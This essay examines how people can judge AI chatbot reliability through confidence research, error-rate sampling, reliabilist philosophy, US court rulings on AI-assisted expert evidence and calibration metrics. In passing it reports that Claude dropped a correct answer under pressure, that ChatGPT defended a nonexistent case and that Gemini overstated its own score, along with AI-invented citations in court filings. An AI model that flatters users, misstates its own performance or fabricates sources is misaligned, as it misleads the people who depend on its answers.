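Speakers who can gain influence by sounding sure have a motive to exaggerate. The harm they suffer when they turn out to be wrong helps restrain them.

*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments on how a mistake damages a confident witness's credibility. Jarrett (2007) describes them in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In the first, 48 students read a court transcript in which a key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted to being uncertain. The students found the sure witness more credible, unless the transcript showed that the witness had been wrong about when a thief left the victim's room, in which case they found the uncertain witness more credible. In the second, 103 people compared two witnesses who disagreed about a car accident.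 They favoured the confident witness until they learned that both had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, and then they favoured the other.

MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney's explanation is that listeners presume a speaker's confidence is a valid guide to accuracy when they have no other information. Once they see how well the speaker's confidence has matched the truth, they go by that record instead.

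Vullioud, Clément and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, argue that people commit themselves to a message by speaking confidently. A committed speaker accepts a penalty if the message proves unreliable, which gives listeners a reason to believe it. In three of their four experiments, participants received the same advice from a confident sender and an unconfident one. They were more likely to follow the confident sender, but after learning that the advice was bad, they trusted the unconfident sender more. The researchers also found that when advice proved wrong, senders whom participants had followed for their confidence lost more trust than senders whom they had followed for their competence.

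A simple calculation shows how such a cost can keep confidence informative. Suppose that sounding confident gains a speaker *g*, because more people accept the message, and costs the speaker *c* in reputation if listeners discover that it was false. Let *p* be the chance that the message is true and *d* the chance that listeners discover an error. Sounding confident then pays only if

*g* > (1 − *p*)*dc*.

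If the loss from a caught error is ten times the gain from sounding confident, and listeners catch every error, people benefit from sounding confident only about claims that are more than 90% likely to be true. If listeners catch one error in five, the threshold falls to 50%. If they catch one in ten, people benefit from sounding confident about everything. Many people also try to be honest, which the calculation leaves out.

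In experiments, Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, found that strong evidence restores trust in a speaker who was confident but wrong, and that weak evidence damages trust in one who was confident and right. They describe one witness who confidently identifies the wrong passenger because the passenger has an identical twin, and another who confidently names the right passenger but could only have been guessing, since the passenger's back was turned. Listeners who can ask a speaker "how do you know?" can therefore judge confidence before the outcome is known.

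#### When nobody finds out

*Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) showed how much the penalty for being confident and wrong depends on feedback. Participants guessed strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, with advice from a fictional adviser. Confident advisers claimed to be 95% sure on average, and unconfident ones 30%. Some advisers were right every time, and others were wrong on five photographs in a row.

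The 184 participants in a first study learned the true weight after each of those five photographs. They gave the confident, inaccurate adviser the lowest average credibility rating, 2.23, compared with 2.84 for an adviser who was equally inaccurate but unsure. The confident, accurate adviser scored 4.00.

A second study, of 377 people, varied the feedback. Participants who got none moved their estimates 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's figure and 60% of the way towards an unconfident one's. Whether the adviser was right made no significant difference to how far they moved. Other participants could find out whether the adviser was right by giving up one of the lottery tickets they stood to win. They did so only 22% of the time, and less often when the adviser was confident (an average of 0.63 times out of a possible five, against 1.58 for an unconfident adviser).

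### Which of these checks apply to AI systems

People usually remember an embarrassing, confident mistake and may speak more carefully afterwards. A chatbot's mistake in one conversation generally doesn't affect its answers in later ones unless the developer retrains the model or the product saves a note about it. Even within a session, poor results may not lower its confidence. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a test in which Google's Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, got fewer than one right on average, and then estimated that it had got 14.4. That version predates Google's current models, which may do better.

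A user who remembers catching a chatbot inventing a source can be more careful next time. This caution protects the user but does not make the chatbot's next confident answer any more informative.

A model also has no reputation of its own to lose, and it may sound confident without being ready to defend its claim, as a committed person would be. Mishra (2026), in *Honest Non-Signals*, showed Anthropic's Claude an altered version of a well-known illusion in which two equal circles look unequal. In his version one circle really was larger, and Claude correctly identified it. When he asked whether it was sure and suggested that this was the familiar illusion, Claude apologised and said that the circles were the same size. In *Mata*, by contrast, ChatGPT was challenged about a court case that did not exist and stood by it. These are single exchanges with different systems, but neither reply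 helped the user tell a true answer from a false one.

But developers have reputations to lose. A company whose chatbot often misleads people may lose customers to its competitors, and journalists and researchers publicise bad answers. Magnus doubted that AI companies would be interested in addressing his concerns about chatbots. Many have since added web search and citations, which suggests he was too pessimistic.

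A developer's reputation still works differently from a speaker's. A doctor who says she is certain has chosen to risk her reputation on that diagnosis. No one at an AI company reads an answer before the user does, so no one has decided that this answer is worth the risk. The company's interest in its reputation is some reason to expect its system to be fairly accurate overall. It is much weaker evidence that the system's confident answers are more accurate than its hesitant ones.

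Developers could tie a model's confidence to its accuracy by penalising confident errors more heavily than hesitant ones in training. This could discourage unfounded confidence as concern for reputation does in people, even though the model has nothing to lose, but someone would have to test whether it had worked. But if customers prefer the more confident adviser, as Price and Stone's students did, a company has a commercial motive to make its product sound sure. Sah and colleagues observe that many human professionals are similarly paid when clients follow their advice, whether or not it is accurate. A company that is embarrassed by one answer may also fix only that answer. As Magnus points out, when a chatbot stops making a notorious mistake, outsiders can't tell whether it has improved in general.

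The user's chance of learning whether an answer was right varies most from question to question. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula soon sees whether it works. Someone who asks why a distant relative emigrated in 1890 may never find out. With questions like the second, users are like the participants who got no feedback, and even a company that cared a great deal about its reputation would have little to fear from a confident error.

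### How people infer an AI's confidence

An AI system can seem confident without saying how sure it is. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments on this, each with 52 to 113 participants. In the first, participants watched another person and a robot decide which of two patches of visual noise contained a faint striped pattern. After each choice, participants rated how confident the person or robot seemed, from 0 to 100. The researchers had simulated both in the same way, so the two differed only in how they were presented.

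Participants sensibly inferred more confidence when the choice was quick, when it was correct, and when an easier pattern led to a correct choice. But they also rated the robot as more confident than the person, as did participants in most of the later experiments.

| Task that participants watched | Description of the AI | Inferred confidence of the person | Inferred confidence of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
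| Finding a faint pattern, at human speed | Robot | 45.7 | 54.2 |
| Finding a faint pattern, at a fast, steady speed | Robot | 52.1 | 64.2 |
| Finding a faint pattern, at a fast, steady speed | Computer algorithm | 48.0 | 56.8 |
| Choosing the country with the larger or smaller population | Computer algorithm | 59.1 | 63.2 |
| Naming the emotion on a face | Computer algorithm | 70.3 | 69.9 |

The gap was largest in visual tasks, smaller for general knowledge, and not significant overall for emotions. In the first experiment, it narrowed as participants watched more choices. When participants did the visual task themselves and then received advice that contradicted their choice, they changed their minds more often if the advice came from an algorithm than if it came from a person.

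Colombatto and Fleming suspected that people saw AI as more confident because they expected it to be more accurate. They showed participants two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%, then made the two equally accurate and asked participants to rate how confident each one was. Participants still rated the algorithm that had done better earlier as more confident, by 58.9 to 55.1. The difference is small, but it shows that beliefs about accuracy can produce impressions of confidence.

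People can count the same evidence twice when they judge how confident an AI sounds. Someone who already thinks computers are accurate may see an answer as confident for that reason, and then treat the confidence as another reason to believe it.

Speed is another cue that may mislead. When a person answers quickly, the question was probably easy for them. A chatbot's speed also depends on its hardware, the size of the model and how many other people are using it. Some systems spend longer on harder problems, so a delay may be a sign of difficulty, but a user would need to know the system well to interpret it. In the first experiment, speed affected ratings of the robot more than ratings of the person.

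These robots and algorithms made simple choices without explaining them. The experiments therefore show what people assume when an AI doesn't say how certain it is, but they don't measure the effect of a chatbot's fluent prose.

### Five other ways to judge a claim

People who can't rely on a source's manner can judge its claims in other ways. Magnus argues that five methods readers use to judge online claims each fail or weaken when the source is a chatbot. He ran his tests on ChatGPT 3.5, in 2023 and earlier. AI systems can now search the web, cite sources and solve open problems in mathematics, and some of his arguments have held up better than others.

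#### Authority

Readers often accept a claim because it comes from an established source. Magnus argues that a chatbot could not be an authority because it has a model of what people write but no separate model of the world. He imagines training a language model on chess games along with commentary and gossip about chess. He thinks it might play decently for a while but would sometimes make an illegal move or tell a story about Bobby Fischer instead of moving.

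Magnus considers an objection based on work by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a language model only on records of the board game Othello and found that it had developed an internal representation of the board. He replies that a chatbot's training text mixes such records with everything else, including discussions of Shakespeare's *Othello*, any of which could mislead it.

This argument is less convincing than it used to be. A system that solves a problem no human had solved can't be repeating an answer from its training text, so what it learned from text must be enough for some reasoning about things other than text. Solving such a problem doesn't make the system an authority on unrelated subjects, such as tenancy law. When a computer has checked a proof, the check is a better reason to believe the theorem than the system's assertion.

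Magnus's argument about citations also needs revising. He wrote that quoting and citing real publications requires looking them up in a database, which a language model on its own does not do, but many systems now look them up. A reader can rely on the authority of whoever wrote the cited page, but only after opening it, because a real page may not support the claim it is cited for.

#### Style

Someone who writes like a physicist probably knows some physics. Magnus explains this with Harry Collins and Robert Evans's distinction between being fluent in a field's language and being able to contribute to the field. Most people who learn to talk like experts also pick up some of the substance, though some can talk convincingly about a subject they don't understand. A chatbot can produce an expert's style without the substance.

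Better AI systems give more correct answers, but they write their remaining wrong answers in the same expert style. A reader who compares two answers from one system therefore learns little from how professional each sounds. A confident tone is part of that style, so it is also a weak sign of accuracy unless tests show that the system's tone changes when it is likely to be wrong.

#### Plausible content

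Readers can also ask whether a claim makes sense. Magnus tried this on ChatGPT's account of the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a label used in only a handful of philosophy papers. In one conversation, ChatGPT wrote that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, which a reader can see is wrong from the name alone.

Checking whether a claim is plausible can expose bad answers, but Magnus denies that it can support good ones. He argues that a plausible claim deserves belief only if the speaker is asserting it and not guessing, and that a chatbot doesn't mark the difference. He also says that a chatbot's expressions of timidity or confidence are set independently of its claims. That is too general, since researchers have traced stated confidence to activity inside a model just after it answers. Plausibility checks probably become less effective at exposing errors as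 systems improve, because an absurd error is easier to notice than a wrong date in an otherwise accurate paragraph.

#### Spot checks

A reader who knows part of a subject can test a source on that part and, if the source does well, trust it on the rest. Magnus calls this "calibration", a different use of the term from the match between confidence and accuracy. It would be a coincidence if a human expert's knowledge ended exactly where the reader's did.

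Testing a chatbot on a familiar topic before trusting it on an unfamiliar one can fail, as ChatGPT's answers about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis show. When Magnus asked about the thesis at the start of a conversation, ChatGPT replied that it had no information. When he instead began with inductive risk, a much-discussed topic in philosophy, it often answered well. He then asked how inductive risk related to the thesis, and it produced several paragraphs that were often terrible. A philosopher who knew about inductive risk but not the thesis would have found the first answer sound and believed the second. The earlier questions also made the chatbot less reliable, because without them it would have said it had no information about the thesis.

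A system with web search could now look for the few papers that use the label, so this trap may no longer work. The wider problem is that the facts a reader already knows are often well documented, and a language model is likely to do well on those too, so a few correct answers about them are weak evidence of how it handles obscure questions. Erlei and Gadiraju point out that people now use one AI system for tasks on which its reliability differs, such as checking grammar and planning travel, and have to form beliefs about it across all of them. A useful sample of its answers has to come from the kind of question the user wants answered.

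#### Several sources

A claim that appears in several sources is more credible if the sources reached it independently. Magnus has the same doubts about asking several chatbots as he has about asking one repeatedly. He also asks why a reader who is going to consult traditional sources as well would consult the chatbot at all.

Finding a source usually takes longer than reading it. A lawyer who doesn't know which cases to look for can ask an AI system for candidates and then read them in a legal database. This saves time even if the lawyer believes nothing the system says about the cases.

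His doubt about asking several chatbots is still reasonable, because they may have learned from much of the same text, and those that search may find the same page. They don't always make the same mistakes, but if three systems repeat a wrong date from one website, the reader has found only one source for it.

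## Checking how often the system is right on your kind of question

A user can estimate how reliable an AI system is by checking a sample of its answers and counting the errors. The harder part is finding questions that resemble the ones the user will really ask, and a trustworthy source of correct answers.

### Drawing and checking a sample

A bookkeeper wants to ask a chatbot which expenses her self-employed clients can deduct from their taxable income. To check how often it is right, she has to decide what counts as the same kind of question. "Questions about tax" is too broad, since a system might handle income tax well and inheritance tax badly. "Can a florist deduct a second-hand van?" is too narrow, since she would never find enough examples. "Can a self-employed person in this country deduct this expense?" covers most of what she will ask, and she has no obvious reason to expect the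 system to do much better on some of these questions than on others.

She can then test the system in five steps:

1. Take real questions, such as those her clients emailed last year, and choose among them at random. Questions she invents will lean towards familiar cases, which may also be easy for the system.
2. Ask them as she would at work, with the same product, settings and hurried wording, and keep a record of the prompts, the date and the model version.
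3. Find the right answers in a source that does not depend on the system, such as the tax authority's guidance. It is best to do this before reading the system's answers, because a persuasive wrong answer could sway her.
4. Count the errors by severity, in categories she chose beforehand.
5. Repeat the test when the developer changes the model.

Severity matters because two systems with the same error rate can make errors of very different seriousness. Suppose a tax adviser checks 200 answers and finds 12 errors. She may be happy to use the system if all 12 are slips in terminology, but probably not if each would have given a client the wrong tax bill.

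Her source of correct answers limits how accurately she can measure the system's error rate. If the guidance, or her reading of it, is wrong in 2% of cases, even a perfect system will seem to be wrong about 2% of the time.

### How many checks are enough

A system that makes mistakes can still get 30 answers out of 30 right. The chance of such a run is 21% if it errs once in 20 answers, and 4% if it errs once in ten.

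Statisticians turn this into an upper bound. Let *p* be the true error rate and *n* the number of checks. If errors are independent of one another, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

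*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the "rule of three", if a user checks n answers and finds no errors, the 95% upper bound on the system's error rate is about 3/n. After 30 clean checks the error rate could still be about 10%, and it takes about 300 clean checks to show that it is below 1%. The 95% is how often the method gives a correct bound over many tests. It is not the chance that this particular system errs less than 10% of the time, because that also depends on what the user knew about the system beforehand.

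The rule of three applies only when there are no errors. If the bookkeeper finds 3 errors in 50 answers, her best estimate of the error rate is 6%, but the Wilson interval, a standard formula, gives a range of roughly 2% to 16%. She would probably accept a 2% error rate and reject a 16% one, so she doesn't yet know enough to decide whether to use the system.

| Result of the test | Error rates compatible with it, at 95% |
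|---|---|
| 0 errors in 30 | Up to about 10% |
| 0 errors in 60 | Up to about 5% |
| 0 errors in 300 | Up to about 1% |
| 3 errors in 50 | About 2% to 16% |
| 12 errors in 200 | About 3.5% to 10% |
| 30 errors in 500 | About 4% to 8% |

Quadrupling the number of checks roughly halves the range of plausible error rates. A single error can also increase the number of checks needed to show that a system is very reliable. With no errors in 300 checks, the upper bound on the error rate is 1%. One error raises it to about 1.6%, and bringing it back to 1% would take about 470 checks in total, with no further errors. Testers should decide on the number of checks in advance, because stopping whenever the results look good will make the system seem better than it is.

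Small samples are much better at exposing bad systems than at confirming good ones. If a system errs 30% of the time, ten checks have a 97% chance of turning up at least one error. Ten checks may be enough for someone choosing between recipes. For drug doses, an error rate of one in 1,000 might be too high, and a tester would need about 3,000 checks without an error to be reasonably confident that the rate is lower. Almost no individual could do that many.

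All these figures assume a random sample and independent errors. If ten of the bookkeeper's 30 questions are about vans, one misunderstanding about vans could make all ten answers wrong, so she would learn less from the sample than from 30 unrelated questions.

### Why a good result may not carry over

A bound applies only to questions like those in the sample. Suppose a chatbot gets 98% of routine tax questions right and 70% of difficult ones. On a sample of 90 routine questions and ten difficult ones, it would score about 95%. But a bookkeeper who answers the routine questions herself and gives the chatbot only the difficult ones will get correct answers just 70% of the time. People often use AI this way, so a test on everyday questions can badly overstate how accurate it will be for them.

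How hard a question seems to a person is an uncertain guide to whether an AI system will get it wrong. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* describes a "jagged frontier", on which models do impressively at some tasks and fail unexpectedly at neighbouring ones, and warns that professionals may not notice when a system has crossed it. It is safest to sample each topic separately, though this multiplies the work. Fifty checks on each of six topics come to 300, and the estimate for each topic is still only as precise as a sample of 50 allows.

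Published benchmarks, the standard tests that developers and researchers use to compare models, often contain hundreds or thousands of questions, so chance has little effect on their results. But they may not resemble the way a particular person uses a model. A tax exam question includes every relevant fact, whereas a client may forget to mention that his family also drives the work van. The testers may also have used a longer prompt or a more expensive setting, and the questions may have appeared in the model's training text. Benchmarks are still useful for ruling systems out, because a chatbot that fails a tax exam is unlikely to do well on the messier questions that clients send.

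Developers can also change a model without changing the product's name, so the bookkeeper can keep her questions and correct answers and rerun them from time to time. A small change in the number of errors may be due to chance. Suppose she found no errors in 30 answers last spring and finds two in 30 now. Even if the system had not changed, two errors scattered at random among the 60 answers would both fall in the later 30 about a quarter of the time. Comparing the answers one by one is more informative, because she can see whether the system now handles a whole group of questions differently. She also has to update her correct answers when the tax law changes.

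### Relying on other people's tests

Most people who ask a chatbot about a rash or a lease can't tell which answers are right, so they have to rely on someone else's tests. A serious objection is that believing a tester is also deference, so they need evidence that the tester is reliable, and then that whoever vouches for the tester is reliable. Coady made a similar point about checking human testimony. Nobody can meet a demand for evidence that never ends, but if people may trust the tester without further evidence, a critic can ask why they may not trust the chatbot in the same way.

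The objection applies to all expertise, not just AI. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) follow the philosopher John Hardwig in observing that nobody can master every subject. Anyone who thinks it reasonable to believe a doctor must think the regress stops somewhere, but that doesn't settle where it stops for AI.

#### Computational reliabilism

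Reliabilists, following Alvin Goldman, hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't show that the process is reliable. This ends the regress immediately, because the believer doesn't need a further argument about the source.

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied the idea to computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust* (2018) and called their view computational reliabilism. A large simulation may have too many steps for any human to follow, which philosophers call essential epistemic opacity. Durán and Formanek argue that researchers can still be justified in believing the results if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it produces trustworthy results most of the time. They list four sources of evidence for reliability: verification and validation, robustness analysis, the history of earlier successes and failures, and expert knowledge. These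 sources suit a chatbot less well than a simulation.

| Evidence | For a simulation | For a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | The program solves its equations correctly | No equations define the right answer to an open question |
| Validation | The results match measurements of the world | Testers can compare answers with the truth, one kind of question at a time |
| Robustness analysis | Different models of the same thing agree | Different chatbots may agree because they learned the same error |
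| History | Similar simulations have worked before | Earlier results lose value when the developer changes the model |
| Expert knowledge | Experts can judge the assumptions and the results | Experts can judge answers in their field, but can't work out an error rate from the model's design |

Validation is the strongest of these for a chatbot, and it amounts to the sampling procedure above. A system with one narrow task, such as finding tumours in scans, is easier to validate because testers can check it on the task its users will give it.

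Computational reliabilism explains how a belief can be justified when nobody understands the process behind it. Like Lackey's requirement that testimony be reliable, it is less helpful to a person deciding what to believe. Durán and Formanek's four kinds of evidence can be used to tell reliable systems from unreliable ones, but specialists have to collect that evidence, so the ordinary user is again taking their word.

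Reliabilism also faces what Earl Conee and Richard Feldman called the generality problem. A chatbot's answer about a van can be classed as answering a question, answering a tax question or answering a question about vans, and the chatbot may have a different error rate for each. Reliabilists need to explain which rate determines whether believing the answer is justified. The bookkeeper faced a practical version of this problem and chose the narrowest kind of question with enough examples to test. That works for making decisions, even if it doesn't settle the philosophical dispute.

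*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* summarises a related proposal by Andrea Ferrario that a user's confidence in a system is justified if it comes from a reliable method of assessment, meaning one that tends to judge systems to be as trustworthy as they are. This still leaves the question of whether the method is reliable, but it is some progress, because one testing organisation can assess hundreds of systems and build up a record that may be easier to judge than any single chatbot's.

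#### Institutional testing

The critic asked why users may take a tester's word but not a chatbot's. A good answer is that users can often find evidence about whether a tester's results are true, even if they can't follow the tests. They can ask whether the tester is independent of the developer, whether it published its method so that rivals could repeat the work, and whether it would suffer for getting the result wrong. Their trust then rests on someone having compared answers with the facts under conditions that discourage cheating. A confident answer from an untested chatbot has no such comparison behind it.

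This answer is only as reliable as the testing behind it. A tester may depend on the developer for money or access, or may have tested an older version. More often, nobody has tested the kind of question the user wants to ask. In that case an institution can't help, and the user has to check the answer or treat it as a lead. Marchal and colleagues also warn that human review of AI systems' work may decline as those systems produce more of our knowledge. If AI systems then assess one another, their agreement will be weak evidence that they are right unless someone keeps checking a sample against independent facts.

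#### Whether reliability is enough

Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and Google Research, base trust in AI systems on three properties that they say others can verify: demonstrable competence, falsifiability and "epistemically virtuous" behaviour. They agree with reliabilists that a system need not understand the truth so long as it reliably tracks it, but competence is only one of their three conditions. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* takes accuracy for granted and adds three more conditions, all of them necessary:

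- Epistemic humility, meaning that the system tells users where its competence ends and what to do about it.
- Epistemic access, meaning that users can inspect the evidence for an answer and challenge it.
- Resistance to epistemic injustice, meaning that the system does not discount what users know from their own experience.

One reason to ask for more than accuracy is that an average doesn't show which answers are wrong. If a system is right 97% of the time, a user can't tell from that figure whether a particular answer is among the other 3%. She may be able to find out from a well-placed warning or a source she can open.

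Requiring all these conditions before believing an answer goes too far. If independent testers found that a system was right in 2,990 of 3,000 answers of some kind, and an error would waste a few minutes of the user's time, she has good reason to rely on it even if it never explains its answers. The paper limits its framework mainly to high-stakes professional work, where the conditions are more plausible. Violating its condition about injustice can reduce accuracy, for example if a medical chatbot ignores what patients say about their own pain. A good sample would include such patients, so that the resulting errors are counted. Ignoring users may be unfair even when it causes no errors, but in that case it isn't a reason to think the answers are false.

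### How US courts decide what expert evidence to admit

US federal courts have long experience with people who must rely on technical claims they can't test. Jurors can rarely judge a chemist's methods, so a judge decides whether the chemist may testify to them at all. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering an expert must show that it is more likely than not that:

- the testimony will help the judge or jury decide the facts;
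- it rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it is the product of reliable principles and methods; and
- it reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges consider, among other things, whether anyone has tested an expert's method and how often that method is known to err. Faegre Drinker's *Treat Your AI Like an Opposing Expert* (2026) quotes a later Supreme Court decision, *General Electric v. Joiner*, to argue that an expert's say-so alone can't connect data to a conclusion, and advises lawyers to judge AI output by the same standard.

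#### Experts who relied on AI

Several judges have refused to admit the work of experts who relied on software or AI that nobody had shown to be reliable, according to rulings quoted on the blog Drug and Device Law. In a 2022 case about a data breach at the hotel company Marriott, an expert fed data into a set of algorithms and clicked "Go". The court rejected the results because he was relying on "his own untested conclusion" that the model suited the case. In the 2023 bankruptcy of Celsius Network, an expert submitted a 172-page report that AI had written within 72 hours. He had not reviewed the sources it cited. The court found numerous errors and no standards controlling how the AI had operated, and excluded the report.

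In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York dispute over a trust, the court took the rare step of testing a chatbot. A witness had used Microsoft's Copilot to cross-check his calculation of damages but could not recall his prompt or explain how Copilot worked. When the court tried a simple version of the calculation, Copilot gave three different answers, none of which matched the witness's figure. At most one of them could be right, so even this small sample cast doubt on Copilot for that task. The court also asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for use in court, and it replied that experts should verify them. The court took this as a sign that Copilot's developers knew it needed supervision. That reply is weaker evidence than the three answers, for the same reason that ChatGPT's assurance about *Varghese* was worth little.

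Judges also consider whether experts understand their tools. In *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions To Exclusion*, Dyer, Karim and Park (2025) describe *Jackson v. Nuvasive*, in which a damages expert used two programs to estimate the value of patents. He could not explain how one of them, Derwent, calculated its scores, and it had apparently named the wrong owner for the patents in the case. He understood the other, IPLytics, but gave its inputs equal weight without a reason. The court excluded his testimony. Understanding how a program works doesn't make it reliable, and he had not shown that either one was a good guide to a patent's value.

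Other exclusions have more to do with the expert's care than with the system's error rate. In January 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota excluded a misinformation expert's declaration in *Kohls v. Ellison* because it cited two academic articles that AI had invented. She held that the false citations destroyed his credibility even if his claims were accurate, according to Minnesota Lawyer's *Judge scolds state over AI errors in ‘deepfakes’ lawsuit* (2025). In *Concord v. Anthropic*, decided that May, Anthropic's Claude had given a real article the wrong title and authors while formatting a citation. The link still led to the right article, and the court struck only the paragraph that contained the error. Both judges were in effect weighing errors by severity. A federal court in Washington State took the stricter approach in 2026 and found an expert's opinions inherently unreliable because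 of invented citations, according to NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026).

Experts may still use AI. In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools* (2025), an expert asked ChatGPT how best to secure a hammer's head to its handle after finishing his report on a hammer. He was "quite amazed" that it agreed with him. The judge admitted his opinion because it rested on decades of experience. ChatGPT's agreement added little, since nobody had established how often it answered such questions correctly.

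The lawyers at Drug and Device Law think courts pay too much attention to hallucinations. They see a deeper problem in that an expert who repeats AI output is no longer giving an expert's opinion. They would exclude AI-generated reports unless someone can validate how the algorithm works, which they believe is impossible for most large language models. Their point about repeating AI output is a good one, but testers can measure how often a system is right without understanding how it works, and a court could use that measurement.

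#### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies when an expert relies on AI, but it may not apply when AI output reaches the jury without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, gives the example of a facial recognition match presented by someone who merely "pressed the button". According to law professor Jeffrey Bellin's abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator.

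In 2025 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed a new Rule 707, which would require machine-generated evidence to meet the reliability requirements of Rule 702. The committee received more than 70 written comments. Law360 Pulse's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports the Justice Department's argument that existing rules were enough, though some litigators warned that judges were already accepting AI evidence at face value. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that a trial lawyers' association feared the rule would catch routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage, and that others feared the cost of technical experts would favour richer litigants.

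The committee redrafted the rule in May 2026. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" instead of all "machine-generated" evidence and would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The accompanying draft note resembles the bookkeeper's procedure in several ways. Judges would consider whether testers had validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether its training data represented the relevant population, whether anyone could reproduce the output, and whether anyone independent of the developer had evaluated the system.

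The draft note also says that judges should usually find that a system nobody can explain has not been shown to be reliable. A party could overcome this by having an expert describe how developers trained the system and by producing validation studies with a low error rate. This is close to computational reliabilism, with the burden of proof on whoever wants others to believe the output. The note doesn't specify how low the error rate must be. A party with only 30 tests, all error-free, could show only that the rate was probably below 10%, and 10% would be alarmingly high for evidence that might send someone to prison.

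The courts' answer to the regress has strengths. Jurors don't have to test anything, the party offering the evidence has to support it, and the opponent has a strong motive to find its faults. This works less well for AI, which lawyers can't cross-examine, so the draft note suggests telling jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable because a machine produced it. The approach also depends on an opponent who can afford to investigate, and most people who consult a chatbot have no opponent.

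Rule 707 is not in force. The committee decided in May to consult technology experts before going further. At the resulting session in October, panellists struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). By 3 November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, Overley reported in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026).

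## Testing whether the system's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones

Someone who knows that a system is right 80% of the time still can't tell which of its answers are wrong. The system's expressed confidence can help only if it tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A tester can find out from the same sample used to measure accuracy, by noting how sure each answer sounds before checking whether it is right.

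### Calibration and discrimination

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, for example, are right. Discrimination is how well a system's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A system discriminates perfectly if it states more confidence in every right answer than in any wrong one.

Four imaginary systems each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. The table names them by the confidence they state.

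| System | Stated confidence | Right answers | Calibrated? | Discriminates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 80% | 80% on all 100 | 80 of 100 | Yes | No |
| 98% or 92% | 98% on 80, 92% on 20 | 80 of 80, 0 of 20 | No | Perfectly |
| 90% or 40% | 90% on 80, 40% on 20 | 72 of 80, 8 of 20 | Yes | Partly |
| Always 98% | 98% on all 100 | 80 of 100 | No | No |

The system that always states 80% confidence is like a weather forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning in a town where it rains on 30% of days. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help people decide which days to carry an umbrella.

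The system that states 98% or 92% is badly overconfident, since every answer it gives at 92% is wrong. But someone who had seen its record could throw out those answers and never be misled. Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination, because a tester can replace each stated number with the accuracy observed at that number. This can't help the system that always states 98%, since its right and wrong answers would still have the same number.

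*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) mentions one such correction, temperature scaling, which adjusts a model's probabilities to fit a set of questions with known answers. The paper also cites evidence that a model's self-assessment becomes less informative when the questions change, so a correction fitted to trivia questions may fail on questions about tax law.

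### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The tester sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that are right. With *n*<sub>*b*</sub> answers in bin *b*, out of *N* altogether,

ECE = Σ (*n*<sub>*b*</sub> / *N*) × |average confidence in *b* − accuracy in *b*|.

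A score of 0 is perfect. The system that always states 98% has only one bin, so its ECE is 0.98 − 0.80, or 0.18.

Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on the choice of bins. If the answers at 98% and 92% go into separate bins, the system's ECE is 0.20. If both go into one bin for 90–100%, the ECE falls to about 0.17, because slight underconfidence on the right answers offsets some of the extreme overconfidence on the wrong ones. ECE also does not measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so the system that always states 80% gets a perfect score.

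The Brier score is calculated from individual answers, without grouping them into bins. For each answer, the tester subtracts 1 if it is right or 0 if it is wrong from the stated probability, then squares the difference. The score is the average of these squares, and lower is better. For an answer given at 90%, the squared difference is 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so confident errors raise the score sharply.

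A system gets its best expected Brier score by stating the true chance that it is right. If that chance is *q*, the expected score for stating *p* is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

Only the squared gap between *p* and *q* depends on what the system states, and it is zero when *p* equals *q*. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. The remaining term, *q*(1 − *q*), is large when answers are about as likely to be right as wrong, and small when they are nearly certain to be one or the other. The Brier score therefore rewards a system both for calibration and for separating answers that are likely to be right from those that are likely to be wrong.

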